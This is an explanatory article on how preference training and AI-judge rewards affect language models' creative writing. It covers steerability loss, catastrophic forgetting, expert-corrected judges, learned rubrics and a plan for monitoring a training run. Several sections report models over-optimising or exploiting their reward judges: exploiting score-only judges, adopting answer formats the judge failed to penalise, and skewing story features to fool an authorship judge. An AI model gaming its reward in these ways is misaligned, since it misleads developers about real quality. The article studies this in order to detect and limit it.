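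These are the results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning:

| New questions | Before training | After training towards one end | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained end by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions for both ends | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

After one-sided training, the model seems to have lost the ability to take the other side. When it couldn't be steered toward the opposing view, it usually couldn't recognize which answer fit that view either, so it was rarely refusing an instruction it could interpret. A model that can't recognize such answers also can't reliably reward them when it scores its own outputs.

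A model's default can shift while the model remains steerable. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation at several strengths of the KL penalty. The default shifted almost completely at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. Models with nearly identical defaults can therefore differ widely in what they will do on request.

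They also ran reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 with a learned reward model, which is closer to how AI feedback works. As the KL coefficient fell from 0.2 to 0.001, the share of questions on which the model chose the trained end rose from 52% to 92%. Steerability declined during training at every setting. The exact figures are uncertain because the test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, and many of these models gave both letters little probability after training.

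Multiple-choice tests also exaggerate the loss. The researchers let the fine-tuned Llama models answer in their own words, and another model rated how well they followed instructions to take the untrained side. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So models that chose the wrong option on almost every question could still write in favour of the untrained side. For fiction, written answers are probably the better measure of the loss.

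### What retraining brings back

Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the damaged models on recognition questions alone (last column of the table). The models became steerable again, but their default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. In free text, they followed instructions slightly better than before any training, averaging 6.63, although some answers were malformed and had to be left out.

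This is good evidence that the loss was reversible, but weaker evidence that the old ability had stayed intact in the weights. The recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, so some of the gain may come from practice on a similar task. A full course of recognition training also took twice as many updates as the training that caused the loss, though most of the recovery came early.

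Some of the recovery was probably new learning. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, steerability started at 46%, fell to 31% after one-sided training, and rose to 66% after recognition training. The researchers didn't give the original model recognition training, so it's unclear how much of the 66% was recovered and how much was newly learned. Each configuration also had only one run, and the labels came from a fixed choice of side rather than from an AI judge.

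Evidence about literary style comes from two studies of models that imitate well-known authors. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human writing to text from a prompted model, but fine-tuning the model reversed this preference. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same reversal after fine-tuning ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Its 28 expert readers had graduate training in creative writing and compared texts without knowing which ones humans had written.

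| After fine-tuning, odds ratio in favour of AI text | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Quality of the writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

If even odds are the baseline, 1.87 means experts chose the AI text about 65% of the time for quality, and 8.16 means about 89% for style. According to the analysis, the reversal came from removing recognisable AI habits, such as dense clichés.

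So earlier training hadn't made good prose unreachable for ChatGPT. However, an author's complete works are a lot of text, so the model may have learned the style from the books rather than recovered an ability it had before. Fine-tuning the underlying base model on the same books would help distinguish these possibilities. If the base model needed far fewer pages to reach the same quality, post-training would have done lasting harm.

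### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on these benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

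Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just written. It raises the probability of things it already does, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have produced. For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, they prove that under certain conditions training ends at

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi:\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=1} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

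Of the policies that always succeed, this one is closest to the starting policy $\pi_0$. In the simplest case, it is $\pi_0$ with the failures removed. If a fraction $p$ of the starting policy's outputs succeed, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, or 0.69 when half of them do.

This result is less reassuring for fiction, because a judge usually gives stories graded scores. Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes only top-scoring stories. If one in 1,000 of the starting model's stories gets the top score, even the closest such policy has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from that model. On-policy training may still take a short route to such a policy, but graded scores make the distance much greater.

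Several later experiments also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) used a Qwen model of the same size on science questions, and supervised fine-tuning again did more damage to earlier abilities and to the internal circuits behind them. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning made forgetting return in robot-control models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy methods avoided catastrophic forgetting on three benchmarks outside the training task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further reinforcement learning barely affected how well a family of reasoning models followed instructions.

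*CapTrack* (2026) is closer to AI feedback because its reward signal was learned. In preliminary tests on legal tasks, GRPO lowered three models' capabilities by about 4% on average, a modest loss similar to that from direct preference optimisation.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found larger losses when they trained image-reading models on five tasks in a row. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 59.5% on outside benchmarks before training, 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the model still lost 6.4 points.

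Luo and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty compares the policy with its reference only on the current task's prompts. A model training on medical questions could stay close to its reference on those questions and still drift when someone asks for a ghost story. They prove that the KL divergence on an old task's prompts limits the loss on that task, but ordinary training doesn't measure this divergence. In their experiments, the usual penalty slowed learning and didn't reliably reduce forgetting, although it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy across the five tasks from 48.5% to 52.2%.

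Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) also dispute the on-policy explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that supervised fine-tuning seems to preserve old abilities poorly mainly because researchers choose settings that maximise performance on the new task. In one comparison, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older tasks. With settings like these, supervised fine-tuning kept old abilities about as well as an on-policy alternative. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so the disagreement is partly about whether they searched widely enough.

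Both sides can accept that a model tends to keep more of its capabilities when training changes it less. In an artificial task with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would change the model least, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The trained model's divergence from the original, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in their language models.

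These results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves a writer's voice. The benchmarks mostly have answer keys, and a model can keep its knowledge of chemistry while its prose becomes bland. A lower score after training doesn't show that a capability is lost either, because these comparisons didn't test whether better prompts or a little retraining would restore the old performance.

### Complaints about released models

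People who read a lot of model-written text have described faults that these benchmarks don't measure. In *hydrogen jukeboxes* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticised fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for cramming striking images into nearly every phrase, whether or not the story needed them. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has worked on model-written poetry since GPT-2, has blamed preference training for ChatGPT's tendency to write rhymed verse even when a user asked for something else. He calls this mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few kinds.

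These informed observations are useful because they name faults that researchers could test for, but they aren't measurements, since critics choose which stories to discuss and usually know that a model wrote them. The complaint about imagery fits the covariance rule, because a judge that scores a vivid phrase highly may score a story with thirty of them even higher, but this explanation is a guess about how these models were trained.

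When a developer doesn't disclose its training, outsiders can do little better than guess whether AI feedback did harm. Suppose a base model writes 20% of its stories in a deadpan voice and the released version writes 1%. Supervised fine-tuning could have caused the whole drop. It could also have cut the share to 10%, with AI feedback causing the rest of the drop. Or it could have cut the share to 0.5%, which AI feedback then doubled. The released model is the same in all three cases, but AI feedback did harm only in the second.

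Developers' statements could help if they included measurements. Moonshot admitted that K2's rubrics may favour confident answers, which is a plausible cause of one habit, but it didn't say how much of the habit the rubrics explain. Intermediate checkpoints are more useful, as tests of variety in the Olmo models showed, because anyone can test the model before and after each training stage.

### An experiment that could settle it

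As in the direct test for variety, a decisive experiment would change only the source of the judgements. Experienced editors would label pairs of stories, and an AI judge would label the same pairs twice, once with a rubric and once without. Reward models of the same size would be trained on each set of labels, then used to train separate copies of the policy with the same prompts and algorithm. Another copy would be trained using randomly shuffled labels to show the effect of the procedure itself.

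The researchers should compare the copies at the same KL divergence from the starting model as well as after the same number of updates. Otherwise, one copy might lose more capability only because it had moved further from that model. They would also need several runs of each kind and stories of similar length.

Editors would then rate the voice of each story at every step of the ladder, without knowing which copy of the model had written it. If voice declined only with the AI judge's labels and a few examples restored it, AI feedback would have made it harder to bring out. If restoring it took nearly as many examples as teaching it from scratch, AI feedback would have eroded it. A similar decline with the editors' labels would suggest that preference training in general was the cause, and a decline with shuffled labels would suggest that the training procedure was.

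None of the studies described here does all of this. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels, but on Reddit summaries and dialogue rather than literary writing. Dierking and colleagues tested defaults, instructions and retraining, but they studied opinions rather than style and did not use an AI judge to supply the rewards. West and Potts had people judge poems, but the models they compared differed in many ways besides who had judged their training data.

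## How can training protect qualities that the judge cannot describe?

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers who train models on fiction have to limit a risk they can't measure well. A few editors with good taste can't supply all the rewards themselves, because a training run can produce a hundred thousand stories, far more than they can read. Ye and Benton tested a compromise in which a cheap judge scores everything and an expert regularly corrects the judge.

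### A judge that an expert keeps correcting

This experiment covered two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, which is a fair test of research taste. The cheap judge was the same model as the policy. The experts were also models, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. Each expert wrote a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100.

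Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, using up to about 100,000 samples. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the maximum and report other methods as a share of them. Training on the uncorrected judge's scores achieved 8% of the maximum gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Both figures come from the last check before the expert's scores began to fall, so further training would have produced worse results.

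In the first version of the correction cycle, the expert critiques some of the policy's latest outputs. A strong model compares ten of these critiques with the cheap judge's own and writes a rubric to bring the judge's assessments closer to the expert's. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, tested them on 800 stories that the expert had scored, and combined the best three. They then trained the policy 50 steps at a time, and the expert scored 100 outputs after each round. When the expert's average score dropped significantly, they stopped training, collected new critiques and rewrote the rubric. They checked often because over-optimisation was difficult to reverse.

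The second version fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. It updates the judge every 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for a decline.

| Judge used in training | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics rewritten from critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
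| Fine-tuned on critiques, smaller sets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, largest set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped with stories, but almost all of the gain came from the first rewrite. Under later rubrics, nearly every story tended to score close to full marks. For plans, new rubrics did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Showing the judge a few graded examples in its prompt was mostly ineffective too, although examples chosen separately for each story topic also recovered about 35%.

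Fine-tuning worked much better but requires a lot of reading. The smallest set for stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. If a human editor spent 20 minutes on each critique, the first batch alone would take 1,000 hours.

The updates had to include the policy's newer stories. Ye and Benton retrained the policy from the beginning with judges saved from different cycles. These judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories similar to the starting model's. But the policy recovered the full gain with the later judges and not with the one that had learned only from the starting model's stories.

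The written critiques also mattered. A judge fine-tuned on the same amount of data, but only to predict the scores, was much easier to exploit, and the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A judge that learned from only the critiques did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores.

This looks bad for tacit qualities, because a score can reflect something that the expert can't put into a critique. But the comparison changes two things at once, since the score-only judge also lost the chance to reason in writing before it scored. The expert is also a language model that writes its critique first, so the critique probably contains most of what determined the score. A human editor's score may reflect much more than her comment does, for example when she writes "I just didn't believe it."

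The expert's instructions already stated some of its taste, such as a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so it's unclear whether the method would work for taste that the expert can't articulate. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and they measured success by the same expert model's scores. A judge that learns to copy an expert may also copy its blind spots, and exploiting them would then count as recovering the gain. Training longer on the expert's own scores also led to mode collapse, so even a perfect copy of this expert wouldn't have protected variety.

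### Learning from finished writing

Good writers have already shown their taste in published work, without having to explain it. A reward based on that work might avoid the cost of critiques and might not be limited to qualities that experts can describe.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper published in October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues first tested whether strong models recognise expert writing. They removed a section from well-written research papers, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements, and used the same two models as judges. Depending on the pairing, the judges preferred the models' sections to the originals 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When given an ordinary generated rubric, the judges preferred the models' sections every time.

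The researchers then used the original sections to improve the rubrics. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the expert's section would score higher than the model-written one. The first rubrics were long lists of facts to cover, so they favoured sections that retold the whole paper. The later rubrics rewarded choosing what belongs in that section. On papers not used in this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the experts' sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the models' sections.

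The method still produces a list of criteria, but no expert had to think of them. It may recover what Collins calls relational knowledge, which experts could have stated but hadn't. It can't recover anything the revising model fails to put into words.

Training Qwen3.5-27B on learned rubrics produced large gains for stories. On a scale where the original author's continuation scores 10, the model went from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 6.8. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 cases. For sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model's version in 16 of 18. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small and the readers had designed the method. The claim that the model beat larger ones depends on rubrics produced by the same process that trained it. The method also helped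 much less with Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0.

Li and colleagues report evidence both for and against the idea that this reward captures quality rather than only surface features. With the learned rubrics, the score gap between human and model writing was 1.39 points for high-quality papers and 0.37 for low-quality ones. A reward that only detected human authorship should have shown a similar gap for both.

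However, the rubric score missed some large changes in the stories' prose.

| | Original authors | Untrained model | Trained on rubrics | Rubrics plus a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per continuation | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Rubric training doubled the length of the model's sentences. Adding a program that rewarded similarity to the author's sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphs reversed most of the increase. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program, though many readers would probably notice the change in rhythm. The program can correct this change only because someone thought to count words per sentence.

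The experiments on research papers show a similar problem. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human originals. The researchers then learned a new set of rubrics by comparing the trained model's writing with the experts'. On the new set, the trained model scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. A second round of training, with both sets, reversed the loss. Each new comparison with expert writing can thus reveal damage that the previous rubrics missed, as long as a model can describe it.

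### Learning from edits

When an editor improves a paragraph, the two versions share a subject and most of their words, so the differences show her taste fairly directly. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on 1,000 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited. With no criteria or explanations in its input, the model learned to prefer the edited version and to predict the quality scores given before and after editing.

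The reward model averaged 74% accuracy across five sets of comparisons, while GPT-4o without examples scored 41%, worse than guessing, because it usually preferred writing by models. But some of the reward model's accuracy comes from distinguishing human text from AI text. In one of the five sets, human writing was always the right choice, and the reward model scored 99.8%. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text that isn't trained to judge quality, scored 100% on the same set. Without that set, the reward model averages 68% and Pangram 56%. So the reward model learned something from the edits beyond how to detect AI text, but less than a reader would infer from the 74% average.

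The reward model was right 67% of the time when it compared a text by an award-winning author with one by a writing student imitating that author. One other version trained on the same edits did equally well, but the remaining eight scored between 36% and 59%. These results aren't surprising, since the training data show how to remove a language model's bad habits but contain little information about the difference between good and excellent writing.

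For each draft, the reward model picked the best of up to 20 edits. Nine professional writers then ranked these picks above randomly chosen edits and unedited drafts. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs overall. Individual writers agreed with it 55% of the time when its scores for a pair were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

A developer who used this reward model in GRPO would have trouble, because GRPO responds to small differences in score within a group, and the model is barely better than chance at judging small differences. Choosing the best of 20 is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a policy against their reward model, so its resistance to exploitation is unknown.

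### Passing for the reference writer

Another option is to reward the policy whenever a judge mistakes its work for that of a chosen writer. The judge needs only examples or knowledge of the writer's work, not a definition of good writing.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests this idea on tasks with checkable answers. A small Qwen model answered questions, and a much stronger DeepSeek model estimated the probability that it had written each answer itself. The reward was the log of that probability. The Qwen model's accuracy rose by 12.4 percentage points on common-sense questions, 13.0 on mathematics, 5.4 on programming and 11.9 on database queries, although correctness was not part of the reward.

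The researchers made small changes to correct answers to see what the judge was responding to. Making an answer wrong lowered the log-probability by 1.2 to 4.3 on average, depending on the subject, while adding a line that affected only the style changed it by 0.6 to 0.8. So the judge responded mostly to substance, at least when compared with one fixed line of style. In another run, with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the score on mathematics fell by 22.7 points because the policy had started writing its final answers in a format that the marking program rejected but the judge did not penalize.

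In fiction, the easiest way to identify an author may have little to do with what makes the author good. Suppose an admired author opens 30% of her stories with dialogue, the policy opens 10% that way, and the judge can see no other difference. If half of the stories it sees are hers, a story that opens with dialogue has a 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, chance of being hers. A story that opens any other way has a 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or 44%, chance. A policy trained against this judge will learn to open every story with dialogue, which the author doesn't do.

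Retraining the judge on the policy's new stories can correct this. Once the policy opens 30% of its stories with dialogue, the judge can no longer use the opening to tell who wrote them, and the reward for it disappears. In theory, a judge that was always up to date would lead the policy to match the author's whole range, including qualities nobody has named, but in practice the policy would match only what the judge can detect. Li and colleagues' trained model, for example, had already moved away from its authors' sentence lengths, and its judge did not detect the change.

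### Making a rubric harder to exploit

Developers can also keep their rubrics and make them less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random part of the rubric at every training step. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it, and $m_k$ is 1 when the criterion counts at this step, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

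All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose the policy has learned to satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. If half of the criteria are dropped at each step, the summary earns a reward only about half the time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria reward the same summary, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so another version of the method drops similar criteria together.

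The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts with a cheap judge, and every 20 steps they had a stronger judge from another company grade the answers. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Best score in the run | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
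| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best score would have given a result ten points higher than continuing with dropout. Yang and colleagues also found that dropout preserved more variety late in training. But on average the method rewards the same criteria as before, and no random selection of those criteria can include a quality that the rubric omits.

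In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to add the missing criteria before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, has one model write a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A second model must confirm that the defect exists and matters. A third rewrites the rubric to catch it, and the system keeps the change only if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewing model approves. In one example, the original rubric checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the system repairs the rubric.

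On nine sets of response pairs where the better one was known, the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response. When the researchers trained three small Qwen models with the rubrics, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

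This procedure can add a requirement that the rubric overlooked, but only if a model notices the defect, names it, and writes a criterion that a judge can apply. Suppose the attacker writes a ghost story that is competent but lifeless. If the second model doesn't notice the problem, the attack fails and the rubric stays the same. If it does notice, the rubric may gain a line such as "the prose feels alive", but the judge may not be able to apply it. Spangher and colleagues' rubric already had criteria for voice, and the marks for them were weak predictors of what readers liked.

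### A monitoring plan for one run

None of these rewards is safe to trust by itself, so the developer also needs to watch for declines in quality during training. Suppose a developer trains a model for 800 steps to write 1,000-word stories, using an AI judge to provide the reward. The plan below combines the checks from earlier sections, with invented sample sizes. The last column gives approximate 95% margins of error, assuming the samples are independent.

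| Check | When | Sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from a second judge | Every 50 steps | 300 stories | ±0.24 points on a change between checkpoints |
| Variety | Every 100 steps | 16 stories for each of 50 prompts | ±3 percentage points for a feature found in 20% of stories |
| Blind comparisons by editors | Every 200 steps | 200 pairs | ±7 percentage points |
| Elicitation tests | Steps 400 and 800 | 100 stories each from the policy and the starting model | ±10 percentage points |

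The second judge should come from a different model family and never supply a reward. Its margin assumes that scores vary by about 1.5 points out of 10 from story to story. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the developer should bring the next editors' check forward. A rise in both is only weak reassurance, because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. A sample of 300 is enough to notice a large change in the average, but Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to measure reliably how well a judge and an expert agree. If the developer updates the training judge during the run, the plan should include an anchor test. If the judge uses a rubric, the self-internalization gap is an easily measured sign of when progress on that rubric has stalled.

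To measure variety, the developer can calculate a Vendi score for each prompt and count specific features, such as types of narrator and ending. If none of 800 stories has a deadpan narrator, that suggests the true share of such stories is below about 0.4%. Stories for the same prompt resemble one another, so the real margins of error are somewhat wider than those in the table.

The editors do the most important work by comparing pairs of stories written for the same prompt, one from the current checkpoint and one from the best earlier checkpoint. They don't know which checkpoint produced which story, and they have no rubric. They choose the better story, then the one with the better voice, and write down a reason only after choosing. These comparisons must stay out of the judge's training data, or they will no longer be an independent test.

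The developer should randomise the order of the stories and pair stories of similar length, whether the judges are models or editors. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through fine-tuning and preference training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but as judges they barely moved towards preferring predictable stories. Instead, they became more easily swayed by length and by which story came first.

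An editor takes about ten minutes to read two stories and choose one, so four rounds of 200 pairs take about 133 hours. The margin of error depends on the number of editors as well as the number of pairs, because each editor has consistent likes and dislikes. If five editors read 40 pairs each and the correlation between choices by the same editor is 0.05, the 200 pairs provide only as much information as about 68 independent pairs, and the margin grows from 7 points to 12. With 20 editors reading ten pairs each, it is about 8 points.

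The elicitation tests use the ladder of prompts and sample passages from the previous section. To cover qualities that nobody can name, editors can choose passages they admire without explaining why, and the developer can ask the starting model and the trained model to continue them. If editors accept 90 of the starting model's 100 continuations and 80 of the trained model's 100, the estimated loss is 10 percentage points, but the true loss could plausibly be from zero to 20.

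The developer should choose the stopping rule before training. One reasonable rule is to pause training if editors prefer the new checkpoint in 87 or fewer of the 200 pairs, on either question. The editors then read another 200 pairs, and training stops if they prefer the new checkpoint in fewer than half of those.

| True share of pairs in which editors prefer the new checkpoint | Chance that one check on one question stops training |
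|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 2% |
| 45% | 33% |
| 40% | 86% |
| 35% | Over 99% |

With four checks and two questions, the chance of stopping a run in which nothing has got worse is at most about 15%. The rule is also likely to miss a small decline at first. Suppose each checkpoint's voice is slightly worse than the last, so that editors would prefer the newer checkpoint in 45% of pairs. If editors compared each checkpoint with the one before it, each check would have only a one-in-three chance of catching the decline. Comparing with the best earlier checkpoint lets the losses add up. By the Bradley–Terry formula, editors would prefer the newer checkpoint in 45% of pairs at the first check after the best one, 40% at the second and 35% at the third, when the rule would almost certainly stop the run.

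When the rule stops training, the developer should return to the best earlier checkpoint, because over-optimisation is hard to train away. The editors' reasons may help to correct the judge before the next attempt. If the editors prefer the old stories but can't say why, the developer can still train the judge on a separate set of their choices, or end the run at that checkpoint.
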